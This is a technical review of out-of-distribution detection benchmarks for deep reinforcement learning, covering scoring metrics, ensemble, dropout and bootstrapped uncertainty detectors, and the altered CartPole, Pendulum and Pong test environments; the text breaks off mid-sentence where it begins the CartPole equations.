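# Benchmarks for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Changed Physics and Corrupted Observations

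## What a detector has to do and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning means recognising, while a trained agent is running, that conditions differ from those it was trained in. A controller that learned to walk on dry ground will keep issuing motor commands on ice, and those commands may not show that the ground has changed. A detector runs alongside the controller and scores each time step, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence of a change. An early warning leaves time for a fallback. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the roadside.

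Many detectors use an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task from different initial weights or data samples. Ensembles have had mixed results. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that an ensemble worked best of the three methods they compared. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, ranked one ensemble detector first and another fourth out of eight detectors. These results are hard to compare without knowing what each ensemble predicts and how each study scored it.

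### The agent and its loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. In LunarLander, which several of the benchmarks use, the agent learns to land a small simulated spacecraft. The state is the full physical situation at one time step. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, which in LunarLander is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and two that indicate whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent responds with an action, which is to fire the left, main or right engine or do nothing. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward, a number that is high for a gentle landing and low for a crash. An episode is one run from the start to a landing, a crash or a time limit, and a rollout is the record of that run.

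In LunarLander, the observation includes nearly all of the state. In the video game Pong, the observation is an image, and a single image does not show how fast the ball is moving.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

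Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

DQN (deep Q-network) is one of two training algorithms that recur in this literature. It trains a neural network to output a value for each available action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Each training step samples transitions from a buffer of past experience and moves the network's estimates towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A periodically updated copy of the network computes that next value, which keeps the targets steady.

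DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as a torque of 1.3, by training an actor network that outputs the action and a critic network that estimates the action's value. The critic learns much as DQN does, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

In the benchmarks training stops at this point. The policy stays fixed while the researchers change the world around it.

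### Where a change can enter

In-distribution (ID) conditions are those under which the policy trained. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) conditions broadly, as those in which any component of the loop between agent and environment departs from the training setup. This can happen in three places.

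A corrupted observation gives the policy wrong readings while the physics stays the same. For example, the lander's tilt sensor dies and reads zero, or noise swamps the velocity readings. In an execution fault, the engines don't carry out the policy's command. The policy might command the left engine, but the main engine fires again because the actuator has stuck. Ordinary logs record only the commanded action, so a detector has to infer this fault from how the craft moves. Changed dynamics are changes to the physics, such as stronger gravity, a heavier body or a weaker motor.

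Other papers use only two classes. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) separates sensor-injected from dynamics-injected anomalies, and Nasvytis and colleagues make a similar distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies. Execution faults then count as dynamics anomalies, which is reasonable because a given command now leads to a different next state. Danesh and Fern, for example, simulate wind in their discrete-action environments by altering a percentage of the agent's left or right actions. Real events can also belong to both classes. Nasvytis and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice adds noise to the camera images and makes the road slippery.

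Under all these definitions, a change in conditions counts as OOD even if each observation looks normal. If the sensor feed lags by five steps, every observation is still a state that the lander passed through, so a detector that looks at one observation at a time has almost no evidence of the change. The change doesn't have to be harmful either. A slight increase in gravity is OOD even if the policy still lands well, so each benchmark needs a rule for which changes are worth detecting. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro evaluate their detectors on altered environments in which the trained policy fails. Danesh and Fern avoid changes that make the policy fail soon after they begin, because a crash is trivial to detect and the aim is to raise the alarm before one. A detector may therefore do well under one rule and badly under the other.

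### Why spotting odd images is a poor guide

Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers, whose labels don't affect which image they receive next. In reinforcement learning, an agent's action helps determine its next observation.

Suppose the lander's main engine sticks halfway through a descent. One step later the craft is slightly too high. The policy changes its action in response, but the stuck engine does not carry out the command, and the error grows until the craft reaches heights and tilts that training rarely covered. By then this single fault has affected every number in the observation.

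Some faults are easier to catch because a detector can react to their later effects. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector that best separated stuck-engine flights from clean ones was a density estimate over states, which ignores actions. Mittag and colleagues warn against interpreting this as a diagnosis of the actuator, because the detector picked up the displaced trajectory.

Because of the loop, consecutive scores also share a history, so a 500-step episode provides far fewer than 500 independent tests. In their later study of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and treated each policy, with all its episodes, as one data point. A study of a single policy cannot show how much of a result is specific to that policy.

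### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many detectors estimate how uncertain a network is, and the estimate is useful only if it captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. For example, if the lander never turned upside down in training, a model will predict poorly when the craft is upside down, and a few thousand such flights would improve its predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much data there is. If the lander trains in gusty wind, a model can learn how widely gusts vary, but even after a million flights it cannot predict the next one.

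A detector that confused epistemic uncertainty with the environment's ordinary randomness would raise an alarm at every gust of wind. Danesh and Fern point out that epistemic uncertainty captures unfamiliar observations more directly, and they use ensembles to account for it. Networks with different starting weights are expected to agree where training data was plentiful and differ where it was scarce. Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each pass, aims to produce a similar spread of outputs with less computation. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro apply both methods to the agent's own network and flag a time step when the spread of its outputs is too large.

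This reasoning has a gap. If gravity doubles while the lander is in an ordinary position, a score computed only from the current observation and action does not change at first, because gravity is not among the eight numbers in the observation. The score can rise only after the lander has drifted somewhere unfamiliar. A score that compares the predicted next state with the actual one can respond after a single step. Even when both scores come from an ensemble, they may well behave differently on the same fault.

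### The parts of a test suite

Every benchmark in this area needs the same six things:

1. A trained policy. OOD-RL-Bench uses one DQN lander with an average return (total reward per episode) of about 230, which its authors count as solving the task.
2. Clean rollouts of that policy. OOD-RL-Bench fits its detectors on 30 of them; Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 per environment.
3. Altered rollouts, with a change of known type and severity. The change may be present from the first step or begin at an onset partway through.
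4. A detector, fitted only on clean rollouts.
5. Labels that mark each time step as clean or OOD.
6. A metric that compares the scores with the labels.

Danesh and Fern alter rollouts by sending corrupted observations to the policy, which reacts to them and flies differently. For five of its nine anomalies, OOD-RL-Bench instead edits the recorded observations after the flight. Every detector then scores an identical record, but the policy never responded to the corruption, so the loop described above is missing. "Sensor noise" is therefore a different test in each suite.

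When a change begins partway through an episode, every later step is labelled OOD, even if the change has had no visible effect yet. One OOD-RL-Bench anomaly strengthens gradually over 200 steps, and its first steps are almost indistinguishable from clean flight. No detector could score perfectly on those steps, so part of the shortfall is due to the labels rather than the detector.

### Scoring the ranking

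AUROC (AUC in some papers) is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD score exceeds a randomly chosen clean score, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one OOD score and one clean score in which the OOD score is higher, with ties counted as half. For example, clean scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and OOD scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 form nine pairs. The OOD score of 0.3 exceeds two of the clean scores, and 0.5 and 0.6 each exceed all three, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the result.

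Two conventions affect how published values compare. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC because they also treat unusually low scores as a sign of change. Their figures therefore cannot fall below 0.5, the chance level, but figures in other papers can. The second convention is the choice of clean scores, which can come from before the onset in the same episode or, in matched-time evaluation, from an undisturbed rollout with the same seed at the same time step. These two comparisons can give very different results because scores often drift during a clean episode.

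### Scoring the alarm

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold. To run a detector, however, someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm, and AUROC doesn't help with that choice.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD steps that score at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean steps that do. A common metric is the FPR at 95% TPR, where the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of OOD steps. In the example above, catching two of the three OOD scores gives a TPR of only 67%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.3. The clean score of 0.4 then triggers an alarm too, which makes the FPR one in three, or 0.33. An uninformative detector gets about 0.95. Setting this threshold requires the OOD scores, which nobody has before deployment, so the metric is only useful for comparing detectors.

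The false-alarm rate is the share of clean time steps that trigger an alarm at the threshold in use. In their study of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues generally set thresholds so that 5% of clean calibration scores lay above them, and the measured false-alarm rates were accordingly between 4.2% and 5.1%. The same detectors' false-positive rates at 95% TPR ranged from 12.8% to 82.9%, so a low false-alarm rate can result from how the threshold was set and be very weak evidence of a good detector.

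A false-alarm rate of 5% per step is also high, because it means about 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode. Danesh and Fern measured rates around 10% and called for rates orders of magnitude lower. Nasvytis and colleagues set their target per episode, allowing an alarm in 1% of clean episodes, which is far stricter than allowing one in 1% of steps.

Detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm. If no alarm comes, OOD-RL-Bench records the number of steps left in the episode. Delay is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would raise its first alarm 20 steps after onset on average, which could seem reasonably fast.

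A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise its alarm very late or never. Suppose the threshold in the example above is the highest score in the clean calibration data, and a single stray score raises it to 0.7. None of the OOD scores would reach the threshold, so the detector would never raise an alarm, even though its AUROC would still be 0.89.

In OOD-RL-Bench, a detector with a high AUROC gave its first alarm late. The top-ranked detector, PEDM, scores each transition by the prediction error of an ensemble of dynamics models. When Mittag and colleagues scaled up the lander's movements from step 166 of 500, PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.927, the best of the eight detectors on that fault. Its first alarm came an average of 297 steps after onset, with 334 steps available. The alarm threshold was the largest score on held-out clean data. Most OOD scores stayed below it, even though they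 exceeded the clean scores from the same time steps. A detector built on simple statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but gave its first alarm after 27 steps.

The later study set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. That study also used other environments and a different set of faults, so the threshold does not account for all of the difference, but the shorter delay makes 297 steps a poor measure of the information in PEDM's scores.

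## 2019 to 2020: uncertainty in the agent's own value network

The first uncertainty-based detectors reused a DQN agent's action-value network, so they needed no separate model. When several estimates of the chosen action's value varied widely, the detectors treated this as a sign of OOD conditions.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a gridworld, a maze of 12 by 4 squares with a wall between its two halves. In training, the agent started at a random position on the left and had to reach a goal on the right. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. The researchers then swapped the two sides and compared the average uncertainty in the original and mirrored mazes over 10,000 training episodes.

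They compared two kinds of network that used dropout with two that used bootstrapped heads, a form of ensemble that takes little computation. With bootstrapped heads, uncertainty in the original maze fell as the agent gathered experience, and it stayed higher in the mirrored maze throughout training. With dropout, uncertainty was erratic. It sometimes grew in the original maze during training, and it was often higher in the mirrored maze early on but lower later.

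The experiment found a signal but did not measure how many false alarms using it would cause. The plots show averages over 30 runs, and two averages can differ even when the values at individual steps overlap heavily.

### Five ways to produce a spread

Each of the following methods produces K estimates of the same action value, Q₁(s, a) to Q_K(s, a). Their mean and variance are:

Q̄(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ Qₖ(s, a)

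Var(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ Qₖ(s, a)² − Q̄(s, a)²

A detector can score the chosen action with either the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. The methods differ in where the K estimates come from.

Monte Carlo dropout takes them all from one network. A layer normally outputs σ(Wv), where v is its input, W its matrix of weights and σ a simple nonlinear function. Dropout switches off some of the layer's units at random:

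output = σ(z ⊙ (Wv))

Here z is a list of zeros and ones, each equal to 1 with probability p, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Dropout is usually active only during training, where it reduces overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept it on after training and passed the same input through the network many times, drawing a new z for each pass to get a separate estimate. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over possible networks according to how well they fit the data and prior assumptions. Their variance formula also includes a constant for noise in the data, which does not change the order of the scores.

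The spread of the estimates should be small on familiar inputs because training reduces the error on those inputs under many different patterns of zeros. Training does not push the estimates to match on unfamiliar inputs.

Monte Carlo DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units:

output = σ((Z ⊙ W)v)

Z is a random matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as W. In a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, dropout makes 64 random choices per pass and DropConnect makes 4,096. The mean and variance are calculated as for dropout, and a wider spread is expected on new inputs for the same reason. Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks*, reported better uncertainty estimates than dropout gave, but on image classification and segmentation rather than reinforcement learning.

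A deep ensemble consists of K complete networks, each trained separately from different random initial weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. The networks' outputs tend to differ where data is scarce, because there they still depend heavily on the initial weights.

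*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced an arrangement that needs less computation, in which one set of hidden layers feeds K separate output layers, called heads. Each head starts from its own random weights. For each stored transition, a random list of K zeros and ones determines which heads learn from it. Sedlmeier and colleagues used ten heads in the 2019 maze and gave each head a 20% chance of learning from any given transition. On average, two heads learned from each transition, and no head learned from about 11% of transitions (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

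Osband and colleagues designed the heads for exploration. The agent follows one head for a whole episode, so it tries a consistent plan instead of unrelated random actions. The shared layers may weaken detection, because if they turn a strange observation into ordinary features, every head will probably output an ordinary value.

Heads can also agree on a new state just because they generalise in the same way. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every head may learn to output zero for all states, including those the agent has never visited, and then the spread disappears. Their remedy is to add a random prior function pₖ to each estimate, which is the output of a randomly initialised network that training never changes:

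Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts only fₖ to bring the sum closer to the usual DQN target. For example, suppose the target in a familiar state is 50 and two prior functions output 3 and −5. Training moves the adjustable parts towards 47 and 55, so both sums approach 50. In an unfamiliar state, training has not cancelled the priors, so the sums are likely to differ. This procedure is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise, but the evidence for using it with deep networks is experimental.

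In the same paper, Osband and colleagues also proved that duplicating the whole training set any number of times doesn't change the distribution of dropout's outputs, because the dropout rate is fixed in advance. Dropout therefore gives the same uncertainty for an outcome seen once as for one seen a thousand times, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) made the rate adjustable during training, which should help, but this version was also unreliable when Sedlmeier and colleagues tested it in the 2019 maze.

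The methods have different costs:

| Method | What training produces | Computation per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | K full passes |
| Monte Carlo DropConnect | One network | K full passes |
| Deep ensemble | K networks | K full passes |
| Bootstrapped heads | One set of hidden layers and K heads | One pass through the hidden layers, then K heads |
| Bootstrapped heads with priors | The same, plus fixed random networks that need storage but no training | The same, plus the fixed networks |

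An extra head adds few parameters. For four actions, a head on a 64-unit layer adds 260, while a second copy of one 64-by-64 hidden layer would add 4,160. The passes can run in parallel, but hardware still limits how many. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used 50 bootstraps in simulation but only five on a real robot, which had to respond in real time.

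### From a spread to an alarm

Suppose five heads estimate the value of moving right in the maze. In a familiar square they output 90, 92, 91, 89 and 93. The mean is 91, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. In an unfamiliar square they output 60, 95, 82, 40 and 73. The mean is 70, the variance is 355.6 and the standard deviation is about 18.9.

The detector then needs a threshold. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a framework called UBOOD, which computes the uncertainty of every training sample and sets the threshold at:

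c = average uncertainty + one standard deviation of the uncertainties

If the variances in training have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 3 + 2 = 5. Only the unfamiliar square is flagged as out-of-distribution, because its variance is 355.6 and the familiar square's is 2.

This threshold is fairly low. If the training uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed it. The real share could be quite different, because variances cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail. Even so, a system that hands control to a human at each alarm would probably need a stricter rule.

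A change in the physics may not affect this score at first, as with the doubled gravity in LunarLander. If a fault makes the agent move two squares for every command, the variance in the familiar square is still 2.

### UBOOD's results

UBOOD's tests used environments that differed from the training setup in gradually increasing steps. In the maze, training used start positions in columns 0 to 4 and goals in columns 7 to 11. Each further configuration shifted the range of start positions one column right and the range of goals one column left. In LunarLander, the researchers trained the agent with the landing pad in the upper left and then moved the pad step by step towards the lower right. They also added the pad's coordinates to the observation.

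The study compared Concrete Dropout, with 40 or 80 passes, against ten bootstrapped heads, with and without a prior. For both bootstrap versions, the chance that a head learned from a given transition was either 70% or 100%, and at 100% every head learned from the same data.

The metric was the F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on OOD steps, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

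F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the maze, the bootstrap versions scored between 0.674 on configuration 1, the nearest to training, and 0.958 on configuration 5. In LunarLander, the best result was 0.903, again on configuration 5, from the version whose heads had a prior and a 70% chance of learning from each transition. The bootstrap scores generally rose with distance from training. Concrete Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the maze and between 0.280 and 0.484 in LunarLander, with no clear relation to distance.

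The lower bootstrap scores are hard to interpret because the study labelled every sample from an altered configuration as OOD. In configuration 1, starts fall in columns 1 to 5 and goals in columns 6 to 10. If the positions are uniformly random, 64% of the pairs of start and goal columns also occur in training. A detector that correctly treated those situations as familiar would be scored as wrong.

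F1 also depends on the share of test steps that are OOD. With equal numbers of clean and OOD steps, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667, almost the same as the bootstrap versions' minimum of 0.674. If OOD steps outnumbered clean ones by four to one, the same detector would score 0.889. Agents that struggle to find the goal take more steps, so the harder maze configurations may well have contributed more OOD samples, which could account for some of the rise in F1.

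The gap between the two methods is more convincing, because the uncertainty curves suggest a problem with dropout's uncertainty estimates that a bad threshold alone would not explain. As training in the maze progressed, the bootstrap version's average uncertainty for the most distant configuration separated from its average for the training configuration, whereas dropout's did not. The bootstrap version's uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell. Dropout's uncertainty dropped sharply between configurations 2 and 3, even though the return fell there too.

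But in both environments, the agent could observe the change directly. The positions of the start, goal and landing pad were part of the network's input, and the physics stayed the same. This is close to the best case for value-network uncertainty, so the scores are weak evidence about how that uncertainty would change under stronger gravity or with a weaker motor.

### Why ensembles were the favourite

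Later in 2019, results from supervised learning also favoured ensembles. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty methods on image, text and online advertising data as the test data became less like the training data. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. The ensembles had ten members.

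One of their metrics was the Brier score, the squared error of predicted probabilities, where lower is better. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the median was 0.299 for ensembles, 0.349 for dropout and 0.425 for a single ordinary network. On ImageNet the ensemble again did best, at 0.667, while dropout's 0.754 was worse than the single network's 0.733. To check whether ensembles did better simply because they were larger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks, but this brought no improvement under medium to strong distortion. Most of the gain from ensembling came with the first five members, which reduces the computation the method needs.

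Ensembles did not perform best in every test. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference performed best under shift. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

These results made ensembles a sensible first choice for reinforcement learning, but a DQN agent learns from targets that depend on its own changing value estimates, rather than from fixed labels as an image classifier does. Its data also changes as its policy improves. In addition, Ovadia and colleagues mostly measured the quality of predicted probabilities, whereas a detector mainly needs to score OOD steps higher than clean ones.

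### A warning from pedestrian avoidance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) had already combined an ensemble with dropout in a simulated robot that avoids a moving pedestrian. The robot's networks predicted the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible movements rather than an action value, because uncertainty about a value mixes several objectives, such as reaching the goal and avoiding a crash. Five networks with 20 dropout passes each produced 100 predictions per time step, which took 32 milliseconds on average. The robot then chose a movement by weighing the mean collision probability, its variance and the time to the goal.

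The team trained the robot with clean observations and then corrupted them in four ways. The robot's uncertainty score, the variance summed over the possible movements, averaged 0.363 under training conditions. It rose to 0.820 with noise on the pedestrian's position and velocity, 1.37 with the velocity hidden, 1.93 when observations went missing at random 20% of the time, and 2.41 with the position hidden. In three of the four tests, the robot also had fewer collisions than a version that ignored uncertainty. With missing observations, their collision rates were about equal.

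In a further test, the observations were intact, but the robot met a pedestrian who did not cooperate to avoid a collision, unlike those it had trained with. The robot's uncertainty did not increase significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggested that the observations may have resembled those from training, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line when they are far away. They also suggested that dropout may have been overconfident.

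Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro later summarised this paper as finding that the score did not increase significantly in novel scenarios. That is too broad, because the score at least doubled in all four tests with corrupted observations. It failed when the pedestrian moved differently, which is a change in the environment's dynamics. A single case cannot establish a general rule, but this one fits the weakness of scores that never compare a prediction with the next state. Detectors built on ensembles began to make that comparison in 2022.

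### Policy entropy, a detector without an ensemble

UBOOD needs a network that estimates action values. Many agents instead have a policy that outputs a probability for each action, and Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, used those probabilities directly. Their score, for a state s, is the entropy of the policy:

H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

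Entropy is low when the policy gives one action most of the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, while four probabilities of 0.25 give 1.39. Training usually concentrates probability on fewer actions in the states the agent visits, so the researchers expected higher entropy in unfamiliar states. Computing the score takes only one pass through a network the agent already runs, but entropy can also be high in a familiar state where two actions are equally good.

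The test used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically. Each agent trained on four levels with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The OOD images came from new levels. The researchers repeated the process 40 times and kept the eight policies that reached the maximum return.

Entropy from the fully trained policies gave a median AUROC of 0.63. Three standard detectors fitted separately to the images did slightly better, scoring 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best median, 0.74, came from the entropy of the same policies saved after their first training update. This contradicts the original reasoning that more training should make entropy more informative. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network responds to general features of the images early in training and later narrows to those that help it play.

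A snapshot from the first update can still serve as a detector, but it has to run as a second network beside the trained policy. Its score is also weak evidence of whether the policy that controls the agent can handle a new level. The sample is small, with eight policies in one game, and the AUROC of the fully trained versions ranged from 0.52 to 0.76.

### No shared test

By 2020 the published results could not show which detector was best, because the studies used different environments and metrics. Sedlmeier and colleagues used a mirrored maze, then a maze and a LunarLander with graded changes, and then new levels of CoinRun. Lütjens and colleagues used their own pedestrian simulator. The metrics included average uncertainty, F1 at a chosen threshold, and AUROC. UBOOD's LunarLander scores are not directly comparable with later ones, because its version moves the landing pad and adds the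 pad's coordinates to the observation.

Image researchers could test on ready-made OOD datasets such as notMNIST, a set of letter images used as unfamiliar inputs to a digit classifier. Sedlmeier and colleagues noted in 2019 that reinforcement learning had no equivalent. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro cited this gap as their reason for building a benchmark in 2021.

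## 2021: building test environments from CartPole, Pendulum and Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro presented their benchmark at a NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning in December 2021. They altered three environments that many researchers already used, all from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard reinforcement learning tasks. In CartPole and Pendulum they changed the physics, and in Pong they corrupted the images that the agent receives. The resulting environments, OOD-CartPole, OOD-Pendulum and OOD-Pong, have 150 altered versions in total. Anyone who has the original environments can rebuild these versions from a short list of numbers.

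### The tasks and the procedure

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The observation has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, which documents the current version, each step earns 1 point. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 or 500 steps, depending on the version.

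In Pendulum, a rod hangs from a fixed pivot, and the agent applies a torque to swing it up and hold it there. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the agent has to build up speed by swinging it back and forth. The observation gives the position of the rod's tip as two coordinates, plus the angular velocity. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page gives the reward for each step as:

r = −(θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001u²)

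Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ is the angular velocity and u is the torque. The best possible reward is 0 and the worst is about −16.3. The rod starts at a random angle, and every episode lasts 200 steps.

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle to return a ball. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained DQN agents for CartPole and Pong, where the agent chooses from a few actions, and a DDPG agent for Pendulum, where the torque can take any value between −2 and 2. Their procedure has five steps:

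1. Train a policy on the default version of a task.
2. Run the trained policy on the altered versions.
3. Identify the versions on which it fails.
4. Score the detectors on those versions.
5. Repeat for the other tasks.

The third step requires a definition of failure, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro give no numerical cut-off. An obvious candidate for CartPole is an average return of 195 out of 200 over 100 episodes, the level at which Google (2020) counts the task as solved in the code for its own copy of the environment. Treating every lower average as failure would be strict, though, because a policy that averages 190 still balances the pole nearly all the time. Pendulum has no such standard. Its episodes never end early, and the return depends heavily on the starting angle, so anyone rebuilding the test environments would have to compare average returns on the default and altered versions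 over many starts.

### The physics grids

Each altered version of CartPole or Pendulum changes one parameter and leaves the others at their defaults. The table gives the range for each parameter.

| Environment | Parameter | Default | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Gravity | 9.8 | 0.98 | 98 |
| CartPole | Mass of the cart | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| CartPole | Length of the pole | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 |
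| CartPole | Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| CartPole | Force of a push | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Pendulum | Gravity | 10 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Pendulum | Mass | 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Pendulum | Length | 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Pendulum | Maximum speed | 8 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Pendulum | Maximum torque | 2 | 0.1 | 40 |

For CartPole, each parameter's default value is either divided or multiplied by a whole number from 2 to 10, which gives 18 values per parameter and 90 versions in all. For Pendulum, the default is either divided or multiplied by 2, 5, 10 or 20, which gives 8 values per parameter and 40 versions.

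Some details of the CartPole code can cause mistakes when rebuilding the environments. The length parameter is half the pole's length, according to a comment in Google's code, so a value of 2 means a pole 4 units long. The same code calculates the total mass, and the product of pole mass and length, only once, when it creates the environment. The cart's mass affects the motion only through that total, so someone who later sets it to 10 without recalculating the total will run the default physics but label the results OOD.

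### Corrupting Pong's images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro corrupted Pong's images with imagecorruptions, a Python package that takes an image, the name of a corruption and a severity level. According to its PyPI page, the package is meant for testing networks on distortions they were not trained on, rather than for supplying extra training data. OOD-Pong uses four of the package's corruptions at five severity levels each, making 20 versions.

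| Corruption | Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | p | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Motion blur | ρ, σ | 10, 3 | 15, 5 | 15, 8 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
| Pixelation | f | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

In the formulas below, x is a pixel's original brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x′ is its brightness after corruption.

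Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

x′ = clip(x + n), where n ~ N(0, σ²)

The clip function replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

Impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, turns a random share p of the pixels fully black or fully white and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = 0 or 1 with probability p, and x′ = x otherwise

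In a standard Pong frame of 160 by 210 pixels, even level 1 changes about 1,000 of the 33,600 pixels.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so that the image smears. For a pixel at position i:

x′(i) = Σₖ wₖ x(i + k·d), for k from −ρ to ρ

wₖ is proportional to exp(−k² / 2σ²), and the weights add up to 1

Here d is a step of one pixel in a random direction within 45° of horizontal. The parameter ρ sets how far the smear can reach, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. This formula follows the code in YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted copy of the original corruption functions. In that code, the weights lie along a single line. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro describe the kernel, or table of weights, only as a rotated Gaussian of size (2ρ + 1) × (2ρ + 1).

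Pixelation shrinks an image of w by h pixels to fw by fh and then enlarges it to its original size. At f = 0.25, each block of 4 by 4 pixels becomes a single shade. Pong's ball is only a few pixels across, so much of its brightness can disappear into the background.

Anyone rebuilding these environments also has to add the noise on the right scale. YAMLE's code divides pixel values by 255 before adding noise, because σ refers to the scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, noise with a σ of 0.38 would be practically invisible. The levels also depend on image size. Those in the table match YAMLE's settings for images at least 65 pixels wide, but for images 64 pixels wide its strongest Gaussian noise has a σ of only 0.18. DQN programs commonly shrink Pong's frames to 84 by 84 pixels before the network receives them. The same level of blur is a much stronger corruption if it is applied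 after the shrinking, because the widest kernel, at 41 pixels, covers about a quarter of the width of a full frame but nearly half the width of a shrunken one.

The functions also draw new random numbers at every call. If a program calls them once per frame, the noise in each frame is independent of the noise in the next, and the blur changes direction from frame to frame. A smeared lens, by contrast, would distort each frame in much the same way as the last. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on a later detector, reports that Nasvytis and colleagues later criticised independent noise on these grounds.

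### Why a longer pole is invisible at first

A change in the physics reaches the observation by a different route from a corrupted image, and the CartPole equations show how. The pole's angular acceleration θ̈ is:

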